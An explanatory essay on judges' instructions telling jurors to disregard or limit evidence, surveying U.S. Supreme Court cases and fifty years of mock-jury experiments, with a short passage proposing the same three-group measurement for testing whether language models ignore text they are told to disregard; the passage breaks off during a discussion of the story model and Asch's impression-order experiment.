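# Limiting instructions to juries, and what they imply for telling AI systems to disregard information

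## What judges tell juries to ignore, and how obedience is measured

In a jury trial, the judge decides what evidence the jurors may use, and the jurors decide the facts. Sometimes jurors hear something before the judge can exclude it, or hear evidence admitted for one purpose that they might use for another. The judge usually responds by instructing them to ignore it or to use it only for the permitted purpose. Lawyers have argued for most of a century about whether anyone can obey such instructions, and psychologists have tested this on volunteers for about fifty years. People who build software on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write the same kind of instructions.

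A judge gave one such order at the murder trial of Charles Miller, who was accused of helping to kidnap, rob and kill a man who had left a bar in Jacksonville, Illinois, in 1980. The main witness against him, Randy Williams, had confessed and made a deal with the state. Miller testified that he had taken no part, and that Williams and another man had come to his trailer afterwards for advice. The prosecutor's second question on cross-examination was, "Why didn't you tell this story to anybody when you got arrested?" Police had told Miller on his arrest that he had a right to stay silent, and prosecutors may not hold that silence against a defendant. His lawyer objected and, out of the jury's hearing, asked for a mistrial, which would have ended the trial and allowed a new one with new jurors. The judge refused, but upheld the objection and told the jurors to "ignore [the] question, for the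 time being". Before they deliberated, the judge told them again, in general terms, to disregard questions that had drawn a successful objection, and they went on to convict Miller.

In *Greer v. Miller* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to let the conviction stand, largely because the judge had stepped in at once and the prosecutor had dropped the subject. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the case depended on whether jurors believed Miller or Williams, and that the prosecutor's question directly attacked Miller's credibility. He added that telling jurors to forget a man's silence also reminds them of it.

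Miller's jurors received an instruction to disregard, which is an order to ignore a piece of evidence altogether. *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), by the law professor David Sklansky, contrasts it with the limiting instruction, which lets jurors use the evidence in some ways but forbids a particular inference. Suppose police question a suspect without the required warnings and he makes a damaging statement. Prosecutors may not offer it as proof of guilt. But if he later testifies to something different, they may read the statement to the jury to show that he is not a truthful witness, and the judge tells jurors to use it only for that purpose. A limiting instruction can also tell jurors to weigh evidence against one defendant but not against a co-defendant.

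A limiting instruction seems harder to follow than an instruction to disregard evidence, because jurors cannot simply try to put the evidence out of mind. They have to consider it carefully for one purpose without using it for another. These purposes are very hard to separate in the example of the unwarned statement, since a juror who decides that the defendant lied about the crime is much closer to deciding that he committed it.

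### Two reasons for keeping evidence out

Inadmissible evidence is information that the law forbids the decision-maker to use, and a good deal of it is both relevant and true. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) divides the rules that exclude relevant evidence into two kinds. "Intrinsic" rules exclude evidence to make the verdict more accurate. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, for instance, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will confuse or mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. "Extrinsic" rules serve some other interest, even if they make the verdict less accurate. Courts exclude what a client told a lawyer so that people can speak freely to their lawyers, and they exclude offers to settle a lawsuit mainly to encourage settlement.

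Some rules belong to both families. A settlement offer is also weak evidence, since people pay to end lawsuits they think they would win. The rule against using Miller's silence belongs to both as well. It is unfair to promise a suspect that his silence will not count against him and then count it. Silence after such a promise is also ambiguous, because an innocent person may have been following the advice.

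The juror's task depends on which of the two reasons applies. If the judge explains that a rumour is worthless, a juror who wants to reach the right verdict already has reason to ignore it. But when the judge excludes a client's admission to his lawyer, the juror has to disregard what may be the best evidence in the case, and accept a greater chance of a wrong verdict, for the sake of people outside the case.

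### The presumption that jurors obey

American courts presume that jurors follow a judge's instructions. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, a commentary for trial lawyers, dates the presumption to *Pennsylvania Co. v. Roy* (1880), in which the Supreme Court declined to assume that jurors were too ignorant to understand instructions or too careless to respect them. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the Court called it an "almost invariable assumption of the law". Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the presumption is "a pragmatic one", based less on certainty that it is true than on a belief that it strikes a reasonable balance between the state and the defendant. Appeals courts therefore do not normally ask what jurors did with the forbidden evidence. Under the test in *Greer*, a defendant has to show an overwhelming probability that the jurors could not follow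 the instruction and a strong likelihood that the evidence was devastating.

Some eminent judges thought limiting instructions were a pretence. Lawyers most often quote Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in his separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Krulewitch v. United States* (1949) that all practising lawyers know the assumption that instructions can overcome prejudicial effects "to be unmitigated fiction". Jackson was writing about conspiracy trials, and his complaint was narrower than the quotation suggests. Prosecutors may use one conspirator's words against the others only after showing that there was a conspiracy. In practice, he said, jurors hear a jumble of things that other people said and did, which helps persuade them that the conspiracy existed.

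Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had made the same point earlier, in *Nash v. United States* (1932). The trial judge had admitted a written statement against one defendant, Keane, and told the jury to consider it only against him. Hand called this a "recognized subterfuge" that asked of jurors "a mental gymnastic which is beyond, not only their powers, but anybody's else". But he excused the practice because it "probably furthers, rather than impedes, the search for truth". That excuse works only if jurors disobey the instruction. Hand thought they would use the statement against the other defendants too, and that the verdicts would probably be better for it.

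Jackson and Hand had no data and were reporting what seemed obvious to an experienced lawyer. Later judges and scholars repeated their doubt until it was as conventional as the presumption that juries follow instructions. Sklansky thinks the doubt is the real myth, and that instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others. Mock-jury experiments broadly support his view that they are imperfect.

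### The confession that names somebody else

For one kind of evidence, the Supreme Court has abandoned the presumption that jurors follow limiting instructions. Suppose two people are tried together, and one of them has confessed to the police, named the other as his partner, and chosen not to testify. His confession can be used against him, but against the other defendant it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement by someone that defendant's lawyer cannot question. The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment gives an accused person the right to face the witnesses against him. In *Delli Paoli v. United States* (1957), the Court had approved the usual solution, which was to let the jury hear the confession and tell them to use it only against the man who made it.

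The U.S. Supreme Court reversed itself in *Bruton v. United States* (1968). George Bruton and William Evans were tried together for an armed postal robbery, and a postal inspector testified that Evans had confessed and named Bruton. The judge told the jurors, after the prosecution's case and again in the final instructions, not to consider the confession against Bruton. They convicted both men. An appeals court threw out Evans's conviction because the police had obtained his first confession unlawfully, which tainted the later ones, and a second jury acquitted him. The same appeals court upheld Bruton's conviction because of the judge's instruction, even though the most damaging evidence at the trial could not properly be used against either man.

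Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that no constitutional question would arise if the jurors had ignored what Evans said about Bruton, but also that nobody could find out whether they had. The Court therefore based its decision on the risk that they had not. In some situations, the chance that jurors will not or cannot follow the instruction is so great, and the consequences for the defendant so grave, that a court may not rely on it. Brennan borrowed an argument from Chief Justice Roger Traynor of California to explain why this instruction is worse than most. Jurors have to decide whether the confession is true, and they cannot very well conclude that A committed the crime with B and then ignore B's part in it when they judge B.

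Justice Byron White dissented, distinguishing between two reasons for excluding evidence. Courts exclude a confession that police coerced from a defendant, even if it is true, to protect other constitutional values, and White agreed that jurors would have great trouble understanding and obeying that rule. Courts exclude a co-defendant's accusation because it is unreliable, since he has every motive to shift the blame. White thought jurors could understand this reason, and that people discount unreliable sources every day. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, took nearly the opposite view, that some hearsay is both highly suspect and very hard to discount. White's position implies that instructions will work better when the reason for them is unreliability, which an experiment can test. He also complained that there had been no new learning about jurors since 1957. This was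 largely fair, as the majority argued mainly from what other judges had written and left the University of Chicago's Jury Project, an early attempt to study juries directly, to a footnote.

The later cases concern how far the exception reaches. In *Richardson*, Clarissa Marsh was on trial with Benjamin Williams for murders committed during a robbery. Williams had confessed, and prosecutors edited his confession to remove any mention of Marsh. It still described a conversation in a car on the way to the house, in which a third man said that he would have to kill the victims. Marsh then testified that she had been in the car, though she said the radio had drowned out the talk. Together, the confession and her testimony suggested that she knew the plan. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an instruction was enough here. Scalia reasoned that a direct accusation is vivid and hard to put out of mind,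 but that when evidence incriminates only by inference, the instruction may keep jurors from starting to draw the inference, so that there is "no incrimination to forget". His reasoning is plausible, but it was a guess, and Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that attentive jurors would draw the inference just by listening. The prosecutor had also invited them to draw it in his closing argument.

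In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion about a confession read aloud with the word "deleted" in place of the defendant's name, because jurors would only have to look up at the defence table to fill in the blank. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), three men were tried together over the killing of an estate agent in the Philippines. One, Carl Stillwell, had told federal agents that he drove the van and that Adam Samia fired the shots. An agent gave the jury a version without Samia's name, in which "the other person he was with pulled the trigger". The Court held by six votes to three that this wording, with a limiting instruction, satisfied the Constitution.

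Justice Elena Kagan's dissent uses an invented robbery as an example. John confesses, "Mary and I went out Saturday night and robbed Bill", and the two are tried together. The prosecution may not use that sentence, and after *Gray* it may not replace "Mary" with "deleted". After *Samia* it may apparently replace "Mary" with "a woman", although Mary is the woman sitting next to John. Jurors will probably realize who is meant, which is hard to dispute, and the majority made little effort to dispute it. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion rests on historical practice, the presumption that jurors obey instructions, earlier cases and the expense of the alternatives, none of which is evidence about how jurors behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the result but thought the history beside the point.

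### What a court can do instead

The alternatives to an instruction all give the decision to someone who never had the information.

The simplest alternative to an instruction is to exclude the evidence before the trial begins. Wistrich and colleagues call shielding jurors from it the best protection there is, but it doesn't help when a lawyer blurts out an improper question. The next most obvious is redaction, which means cutting the forbidden part and leaving the rest. The commentary from Temple Law School recommends it for recorded police interviews in which a detective tells the suspect "I know that you were right there", since jurors are unlikely to treat the detective's certainty as mere background. But redaction can distort what remains. If the prosecution had cut all mention of the "other person" from Stillwell's confession, he would have seemed to be alone in the van with the victim,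 and jurors might have taken him for the gunman. Redaction is also difficult when a witness is speaking from memory.

Separate trials solve the co-defendant problem because only the confessing defendant's jury hears the confession. The objection is the burden of holding more trials. In *Richardson* the Court noted that joint trials had made up almost a third of federal criminal trials over the previous five years. Separate trials also make victims testify repeatedly, can end in inconsistent verdicts, and favour defendants tried later, who have already seen the prosecution's case. Stevens thought this concern was exaggerated, since two trials would usually be enough and a defendant who has confessed will often plead guilty.

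Once jurors have heard the evidence, the alternative to an instruction is a mistrial with a new jury, which Miller's lawyer wanted but which discards all the work done so far. Similarly, a judge sitting without a jury can withdraw and pass the case to a colleague who has not seen the material. Courts generally presume instead that judges can ignore it, although judges have had trouble doing so in experiments. An instruction takes only a few seconds by comparison, which partly explains why courts rely on it so heavily.

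### Three groups and a ratio

Brennan was right that nobody can tell whether a particular jury ignored a particular confession, because no one can rerun the trial to see what the same jurors would have decided had they never heard it. Experimenters can instead compare groups of mock jurors, people who read or watch a trial and give a verdict with no legal effect. Each mock juror is randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first never sees the inadmissible evidence, the second sees it with no instruction against using it, and the third sees it and is then instructed not to use it. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in what they were shown and told. The first group's verdicts, called the blinded baseline, therefore estimate what the third group would have decided without the evidence. Jurors in the third group are being asked to bracket the evidence,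 which means deciding as they would have if they didn't know about it.

The result fits in one number, the share of the evidence's influence that survives the instruction:

remaining effect = (instructed − never exposed) / (exposed − never exposed)

In an invented example, 20% of mock jurors convict without seeing the evidence, 50% convict after seeing it with no instruction, and 41% convict after seeing it and being told to ignore it. The evidence raises the conviction rate by 30 percentage points without the instruction and by 21 points with it. The remaining effect is therefore 21/30, or 0.7, which means the instruction removed three tenths of the evidence's influence.

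If the instructed group had convicted at 20%, the figure would be 0, meaning the instruction worked completely. At 50% it would be 1, meaning the instruction had no effect. The figure can also fall below 0 or above 1. A rate of 56% gives 1.2, which means the instruction backfired and made the evidence count for more, as Brennan feared in Miller's case. A rate of 14% gives −0.2, which means jurors overcorrected and treated the defendant more leniently than people who never heard the evidence.

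We can restate the judges' disagreement on this scale. The decision in *Delli Paoli* depends on a figure near 0. The majority in *Bruton* wrote that the effect was the same as if the judge had given no instruction, which is a 1 if taken literally. White expected a figure close to 0 for unreliable evidence and conceded a higher one for a defendant's own coerced confession. Sklansky holds that the figure is in between and varies with the circumstances.

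All three groups are necessary because leaving one out can change the conclusion. An experimenter who compared only the second and third would find that the instruction lowered convictions from 50% to 41%, and might report that it works. With only the first and third, the same experimenter would see convictions of 20% and 41%, and might report that it fails.

The ratio's denominator is the difference the evidence made without an instruction, so the ratio is erratic when that difference is small and undefined when it is zero. Estimating it also takes many participants. With 100 mock jurors in each group, the 0.7 above has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way, a range that includes both an instruction that removed most of the influence and one that did nothing. The ratio also leaves out the size of the harm. If evidence raises convictions from 20% to 22% and the instruction fails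 completely, the ratio is 1 but there are only two additional convictions per hundred defendants, compared with twenty-one in the invented case, where the ratio is 0.7. *Bruton* rested on both the chance that the instruction fails and the consequences for the defendant if it does, so the gap in percentage points should be reported alongside the ratio.

Limiting instructions also make obedience harder to measure. When jurors are allowed to use a statement to judge whether the defendant is truthful, some will properly believe him less and convict for that reason, so a remaining effect above 0 does not prove disobedience. The measure is clearest when the law allows the evidence no influence on the verdict in question, as with Evans's confession in the case against Bruton.

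The same measurement works for language models. A model computes its answer from its whole context, which is all the text it receives before answering, including the developer's instructions, any documents, and the earlier messages in the conversation. If a user pastes in a report and adds "ignore the third paragraph", the paragraph stays in the context alongside the instruction. As with a juror, we don't know in advance whether the answer will be the same as it would have been without the paragraph. To test this, the three groups become three versions of the context: one without the paragraph, one with it, and one with both the paragraph and the instruction to ignore it. The experimenter is better placed than Brennan was, because the same model can take all three versions, each time with no memory of the others. Deleting the paragraph is also easier than removing evidence from a jury's memory,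 since it doesn't require a new trial with a new jury, but someone has to know beforehand which paragraph to delete.

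## What fifty years of mock-jury experiments found

The earliest published experiment on these instructions that Sklansky could find comes from the University of Chicago's Jury Project, which the majority in *Bruton* mentioned only in a footnote. In the 1950s, its staff taped a mock trial in which a stenographer sued a driver who had collided with the car she was riding in. With the court's consent, they played the tape to people on jury duty, who deliberated and returned a nonbinding verdict. American law does not let jurors treat a driver's liability insurance as evidence that he drove carelessly, so the researchers made three versions of the tape. In the first, the driver mentioned that he had no insurance. In the second, he mentioned that he was insured, and nobody remarked on it. In the third, he mentioned that he was insured, his lawyer objected, and the judge told the jury to disregard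 the statement.

*The University of Chicago Jury Project* (Broeder, 1959) reported that juries awarded the stenographer an average of $33,000 when the driver had no insurance, $37,000 when he had it and nobody objected, and $46,000 when the judge told them to ignore it. So the instruction, or something that came with it, added $9,000. Yet the instruction did keep jurors from talking about insurance during their deliberations, so anyone judging by the discussion alone would have thought it had worked.

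Tanford (1990) opened *The Law and Psychology of Jury Instructions* with this result, wrote that the jurors "did the exact opposite of what they were told", and went on to suggest that courts abandon such instructions. The experiment is too weak to support such strong conclusions. Only thirty juries heard the case, roughly ten for each version, and Broeder does not report how much the awards varied within a group. The lawyer's objection and the judge's instruction always came together, so either could have drawn attention to the insurance.

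The $33,000 group is not a blinded baseline either, although Tanford describes it as the group with no evidence of insurance. Those jurors had learned that the driver had no insurer to pay the award, and Broeder concluded that juries award less when they know this. If we use $33,000 as the baseline anyway, the remaining effect is 13,000/4,000, or 3.25, which is so high largely because the denominator is small. The project had no group that heard nothing about whether the driver was insured, and even jurors in such a group might have guessed. Sklansky cites researchers who watched videotapes of real civil juries in Arizona and found that jurors often speculated about insurance when nobody had mentioned it.

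### A wiretap and a stakeout

Psychologists took up the question in the 1970s, mostly with college students who read, heard or watched a short fictional trial. In *Effects of Inadmissible Evidence on the Decisions of Simulated Jurors* (Sue, Smith and Caldwell, 1973), an instruction to disregard an incriminating wiretap recording did not eliminate its effect. By the usual account, the recording mattered only when the rest of the prosecution's case was weak. That is plausible, because jurors who already have strong evidence will mostly convict anyway. It's also bad news for the courts, since a defendant most needs the instruction to work when the case is weak. But the result may not be reliable, since Sklansky notes that an unpublished attempt to repeat it failed.

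In *Effects of Inadmissible Evidence and Level of Judicial Admonishment to Disregard*, Wolf and Montgomery (1977) presented mock jurors with a police officer's testimony about what he had seen on a stakeout. The judge ruled the testimony inadmissible. Jurors ignored it when the judge only made that ruling, but used it when he also admonished them to disregard it. This is stronger evidence of a backfire than the insurance experiment, because the ruling was the same and only the admonition changed.

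Sklansky objects that the reason for the ruling was bizarre. The defence lawyer had argued that the stakeout "did not legally extend to" anything the officer observed about the defendant, a phrase that is meaningless to a layperson and unclear even to a lawyer. A forceful order to obey a senseless rule may well irritate people when the same order to obey a sensible rule would not. A bigger obstacle to drawing a general lesson is that Linda Demaine's *In Search of an Anti-Elephant* (2008) also used inadmissible police testimony and found nearly the reverse. Her mock jurors followed an elaborate instruction but not a minimal one.

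This kind of disagreement is found throughout the literature. Sklansky lists thirty-three published studies, and almost none of their specific results has been replicated. This is partly because psychologists seldom repeat each other's designs exactly, but he says that even studies with the same design generally get different results.

### Forty-eight studies together

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 48 studies, with 175 tests and 8,474 participants. It found that inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favoured, and that telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively eliminate the influence. The remaining influence was "small" but "quite robust", whether the evidence favoured the prosecution or the defence. It was smaller when the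 judge gave a reason that jurors could appreciate.

Steblay and colleagues called the effect "small", a word psychologists conventionally use for a correlation of about 0.1. In a close case, where about half of all mock jurors convict, a correlation of 0.1 between hearing the evidence and convicting means that 55% convict with the evidence and 45% without it. If they meant the word in that sense, hearing the evidence would lead to ten more convictions in every hundred close cases, even after the judge had told the jury to ignore it.

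Even so, ten points is only the numerator of the remaining effect. If the same evidence with no instruction would have raised convictions from 45% to 85%, the remaining effect is 10/40, or 0.25. If it would have raised them only to 55%, the remaining effect is 10/10, or 1.

So people can read the same meta-analysis in opposite ways without misreporting it. The University of Toronto's research digest, *Criminological Highlights* (Doob, Finlay and colleagues, 2007), reported in its headline that an instruction to disregard evidence "does not erase its impact". One of the digest's editors, Anthony Doob, had co-written two of the early studies in which limiting instructions failed. Sklansky read the same findings as showing that instructions work, but imperfectly. The sceptical commentary from Temple Law School quotes Sklansky as saying that there are two well-known facts about these instructions,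 that courts rely on them and that "they do not work", but he wrote this to summarise the view he was attacking.

Steblay and colleagues also looked at evidence that the judge allowed over a lawyer's objection. The dispute accentuated the evidence, which had a significant effect on verdicts. This fits the suspicion that the objection caused some of the harm in the Chicago experiment, and it complicates the choice of a comparison group. If the exposed group hears the judge overrule an objection, the evidence may influence them more than if nobody had objected. That would increase the denominator of the remaining effect and make the instruction look more effective than it was.

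Reinard and Reynolds (1976) had dealt with this problem by using both kinds of exposed group, an instructed group, and a group that never saw the evidence. They concluded that jurors did not disregard the evidence. But they had sixty students, about fifteen per group. With groups that small, two conviction rates near 50% must differ by about 36 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

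### Sklansky's defence of instructions

Sklansky thinks the sceptics confuse forgetting a fact with not using it. Nobody can forget something on purpose, and trying tends to make it more memorable. But judges usually ask jurors only to leave a fact out of the reasons for their verdict, not to forget it. Every legal system assumes that judges, at least, can do this, since applying any legal rule means giving some facts weight and others none. If people couldn't do it, he argues, the problem would extend far beyond juries.

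He also thinks that sceptics hold instructions to an absurd standard because they imagine the jury as a kind of oracle, which any contamination ruins, rather than a committee, which can work well enough in imperfect conditions. He would ask instead whether the errors that instructions fail to prevent add appreciably to the errors that jury trials contain anyway. He applies an even lower standard when a rule protects something outside the courtroom. For example, he suggests that people will go on confiding in their lawyers even if a leaked confidence might slightly influence some future jury.

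This is a sensible standard for someone designing a court system. It's less comforting to a defendant in a close case whose jury has just heard something it shouldn't have, and no one can apply it with any precision, because no one knows how often juries are wrong to begin with. The distinction between forgetting information and not using it is the more valuable part of the argument. But it shows only that people can obey an instruction to disregard evidence, and experiments are needed to find out how far they do.

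Sklansky first complains about how people report the experiments. Cornish and Sealy's *Juries and the Rules of Evidence* (1973), an early study at the London School of Economics, tested mock jurors on two cases, a rape and a theft. In both, a previous conviction for a similar offence made jurors more likely to convict, and an instruction to disregard it removed the effect completely. Cornish and Sealy concluded that "juries give real weight to an instruction to disregard". Some later authors reported that the instruction had worked only in the rape case, others that it had helped slightly, and others that it had done nothing.

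As in the London study, mock jurors followed instructions to disregard news coverage in a 1966 study and illegally obtained evidence in a 1999 one, both on Sklansky's list. In a few other studies on the list, they obeyed only under some conditions.

### Flaws in the experiments

Sklansky then argues that the experiments' designs are biased against finding that instructions work. His best point is that some experimenters wrote a case that would be a toss-up without the evidence at issue, but included no group that heard that evidence without an instruction. He likens this to testing a drug by comparing patients who took it with people who were never ill. Even a drug that halved the symptoms would look like a failure.

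Some of the instructions also could not have worked even if jurors had followed them. Greene and Dodge (1995), in *The Influence of Prior Record Evidence on Juror Decision Making*, told mock jurors in a bank robbery case about the defendant's earlier trial. The jurors were instructed to use it only as far as it helped in "determining the identity of the person who committed the bank robbery", which was the question they had to answer. A juror who followed this instruction could still reason that a man who had committed one crime had probably committed this one, which is the inference the law is meant to prevent. The instruction made no significant difference, and the experimenters concluded that limiting instructions don't work.

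Sklansky is right that testing an incoherent instruction tells us little about how well a clear one works. But he concedes that real judges sometimes give incoherent instructions too, for reasons that nobody explains to the jury. Experiments with bad instructions therefore belong in the average if we want to know what instructions achieve in actual courtrooms. We should exclude them only if we want to know whether jurors can follow a clear instruction.

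Sklansky also points out that some researchers treat a statistically insignificant difference as proof of no difference. When convictions fall after an instruction, but not by enough to rule out chance, they report that the instruction had no effect. The same mistake can make instructions look effective. If an instructed group convicts slightly more often than a group that never heard the evidence, and the experiment is too small to tell whether the gap is real, a researcher may report that the jurors complied. Sklansky mentions one study that came close to this, and some of the apparent successes he lists may have the same weakness.

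The most obvious worry about mock-jury experiments is that people may reason differently when their verdict can't send anyone to prison. Sklansky answers that researchers who have compared mock jurors with real ones have found no large, consistent differences in how they reason. That is reassuring about mock jurors in general, but it doesn't test whether jurors obey limiting instructions. Hastie and colleagues watched mock juries apparently follow instructions but gave the result little weight, because people may be "abnormally well-behaved" while social scientists are observing them.

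Results also depend on what the experimenter asks. Most studies collect individual verdicts without deliberation, which probably makes instructions look less effective than they are, and some ask whether the defendant is guilty instead of how the juror would vote. The answers can differ. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994), in *Mock Jurors Versus Mock Juries*, found that after an instruction, deliberating jurors changed their verdicts but not their private beliefs. For a court this counts as success, since the law requires jurors to base their verdict on the admissible evidence but doesn't require them to believe the verdict.

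Publication bias is harder to judge. Journals prefer positive results, and Sklansky points out that in this field the positive result is usually that forbidden evidence influenced the jury, so experiments in which instructions worked may not have been published. He adds that many of the researchers expected instructions to fail and enjoyed proving lawyers wrong. His argument is reasonable, but he is inferring bias from motives. Steblay and colleagues included some unpublished results and calculated how many missing null studies it would take to make their findings statistically insignificant. The numbers were large enough to suggest that the effects are real but, as Sklansky says, they don't measure how much publication bias has exaggerated the size of those effects.

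### A larger experiment from 2024

Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, avoided several of these problems. They tested 1,432 people in the United States, published their plans before collecting the data, and included all the necessary groups. Participants listened to about five minutes of deliberately ambiguous evidence on whether Jason Wells had stolen $5,200 from his employer's safe. Some also heard about a previous crime, and others about an illegal wiretap that had recorded Wells admitting the theft.

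The researchers expected the criminal record to affect verdicts and planned to study ways of countering it, but they detected no effect. They tried five versions, making the earlier crime more similar to the new one and having a police officer report it instead of a co-worker. Conviction rates ranged from about 47% to 61%, against 56% with no record mentioned, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With about eighty people in each group, any one comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten points, so the results don't prove that criminal records have no effect. They are still surprising, because researchers generally start from the premise, as *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* does, that inadmissible evidence biases jurors towards conviction. They also matter for the older studies, many of which used previous convictions, because if those convictions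 didn't influence jurors, the instructions had no influence to remove.

The wiretap had a very large effect on the votes. Engel and colleagues report their results as odds (guilty votes per vote to acquit), which convert to the following rates.

| What participants heard | Guilty verdicts | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% | |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% | 1 |
| Wiretap, plain instruction to disregard it | 82% | 0.7 |
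| Wiretap, instruction explaining that it violated the defendant's rights | 83% | 0.7 |
| Wiretap, instruction admitting that ignoring it is hard and asking for an effort | 75% | 0.5 |
| Wiretap, instruction plus a bonus for matching the majority who never heard it | 75% | 0.5 |

Every instruction reduced the wiretap's influence by a statistically significant amount, but a significant effect always remained. This supports Sklansky's claim that instructions do something. It gives much less support to the idea that the remaining effect is modest, because the plain instruction left a gap of 26 percentage points. How large the reduction looks depends heavily on the measure. The plain instruction cut the odds of a guilty vote by 71%, from 16 to 1 down to less than 5 to 1, but it removed just under a third of the wiretap's effect on the percentage of guilty votes.

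These figures are less precise than they look in the table. The margin of error on the 0.7 is about 0.25 either way. Engel and colleagues also recruited participants in waves, with the no-wiretap group in the first, the uninstructed wiretap group in the fourth and the instructed groups in the fifth, so assignment among the three was not fully random. Participants did not deliberate. The bonus was also a flawed test of whether they disregarded the wiretap. They earned 50 cents if they voted with the majority of people who had never heard it, and 56% of those people had voted guilty, so a participant who guessed the majority correctly would have convicted whether or not he had disregarded the wiretap.

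### Jurors who lean too far the other way

A few experimenters have found signs of overcorrection. *Pretrial Publicity* (Freedman and colleagues, 1998) found that news coverage before the trial did not raise conviction rates, but coverage followed by an instruction to disregard it lowered them slightly. Engel and colleagues found a hint of the same effect with Wells's criminal record. When they told participants that ignoring the record would be hard and asked them to make an effort, about 40% convicted, compared with 56% of those who never heard about the record. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

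In both experiments the information had no measurable influence on its own, so the instruction had nothing to correct. Perhaps jurors assumed that they must be biased and adjusted for it, or perhaps a judge who scolds the prosecution makes people warier of convicting in general. The second explanation would be a problem for the other experiments too, because a general reluctance to convict would lower the instructed group's conviction rate just as partial obedience would.

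Forbidden evidence that favours the defence can help separate obedience to the judge from a general leaning towards acquittal, because jurors who ignore it should convict more often. In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial containing forbidden evidence for one side or the other. The jurors were junior-college students, according to the Justice Department's abstract of the study. They disregarded the evidence of guilt, as the judge asked, but still used the evidence of innocence. A general leaning towards acquittal would produce that pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation, because forbidden evidence kept some of its influence in both directions in the meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues.

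## The wiretap experiments: whether jurors cannot or will not ignore evidence

In the experiment by Thompson and colleagues, mock jurors obeyed the judge's instruction to ignore evidence when it pointed to guilt, but not when it pointed to innocence. If people were unable to put evidence aside, they should have failed both times. Psychologists disagree about how much choice jurors have. The answer matters to courts because a judge may do better by giving jurors a reason to ignore the evidence if they are able but unwilling, whereas if they are unable, the only remedy is to keep it from them.

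The psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers ran the best-known experiment on the question, reported in *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (1997). They gave college students a summary of the trial of a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The evidence against him was weak. One group read only this summary. The other three also learned of a wiretapped phone call in which he incriminated himself to a friend.

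For one of those three groups, the judge admitted the recording over the defence's objection. For the other two, he excluded it and told the jurors to disregard it. He told one of these groups that he did so because the police had no warrant for the wiretap, and the other that he did so because the recording was so hard to hear that nobody could tell what the man had said. The remaining effects are calculated from the verdicts that Wistrich and colleagues report.

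| What the students learned | Guilty verdicts | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|
| No recording | 24% | |
| Recording, admitted | 79% | 1 |
| Recording, excluded because police had no warrant | 55% | 0.6 |
| Recording, excluded because it was inaudible | 24% | 0 |

The last two groups had learned of the same phone call and received the same order to disregard it, so the difference between them must come from the reason given for the order. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that jurors cannot ignore what they have heard. It also supports Justice White's guess in *Bruton* that instructions work better when the excluded evidence is unreliable.

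However, the students in the inaudible group may not have been obeying the judge. A juror who believes the recording is inaudible would give it little weight even if the judge had admitted it. Their verdicts show that people can discount something they have stopped believing. In the warrant case, the law requires jurors to set aside a confession they still believe, which is harder, and there the instruction removed a little under half of the recording's influence.

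The numbers are also rough, because Kassin and Sommers had only about twenty students in each group. The 0 in the table has a margin of error of roughly 0.5 either way. The 79% may be too high, because the judge overruled an objection before admitting the recording, and Steblay and colleagues found that such disputes make evidence stand out more.

### Why people might be unable to ignore evidence

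One explanation is that trying not to think about something keeps it in mind. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this an ironic process. Someone suppressing a thought has to check now and then that it is gone, which requires keeping it available for comparison. Wistrich and colleagues borrow the example of an alcoholic who thinks about beer by congratulating himself on not having thought about it for five hours. When the person is tired or distracted, the checking continues but the effort to think of other things weakens, and the thought comes back more strongly.

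In the experiment that made the idea famous, Wegner and colleagues told students not to think of a white bear. The students thought of one more than once a minute. Afterwards, when they no longer had to suppress the thought, they had it more often than they otherwise would have. (The test is much older. Sklansky traces it to Tolstoy's childhood, when his older brother invented a game of standing in a corner and not thinking of a white bear. Tolstoy couldn't do it.)

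The theory implies that jurors do worst when their minds are busiest. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* points out that jurors' minds are usually busy, since they have to remember long instructions while following complicated evidence. But as Sklansky says, remembering a confession is not the same as using it, so something else has to explain why an instruction would produce more guilty votes.

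The story model offers such an explanation. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington, who developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s, proposed that jurors combine the evidence with what they know about the world to make a story. Jurors then learn the legal categories from the judge, such as murder and manslaughter, and look for the one that fits their story. The story also affects how they understand the rest of the evidence.

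Suppose the man in the murder case had quarrelled with his wife a week before she died, and his alibi was vague. A juror who has heard him confess will probably take the quarrel as a motive and the alibi as a lie. After the judge strikes out the confession, the quarrel still looks like a motive. To comply fully, the juror would have to work out how the quarrel would have looked if he had never heard the confession, and he may not realize that the confession changed his view of it.

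Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Solomon Asch that shows how early information can do this. Asch read people six adjectives about a person, either starting with "intelligent" and ending with "envious" or in the reverse order. Those who heard "intelligent" first mostly pictured an able person with some faults, while those who heard "envious" first pictured someone whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. The order also affected how favourably people took words in the middle of the list, such as "impulsive".

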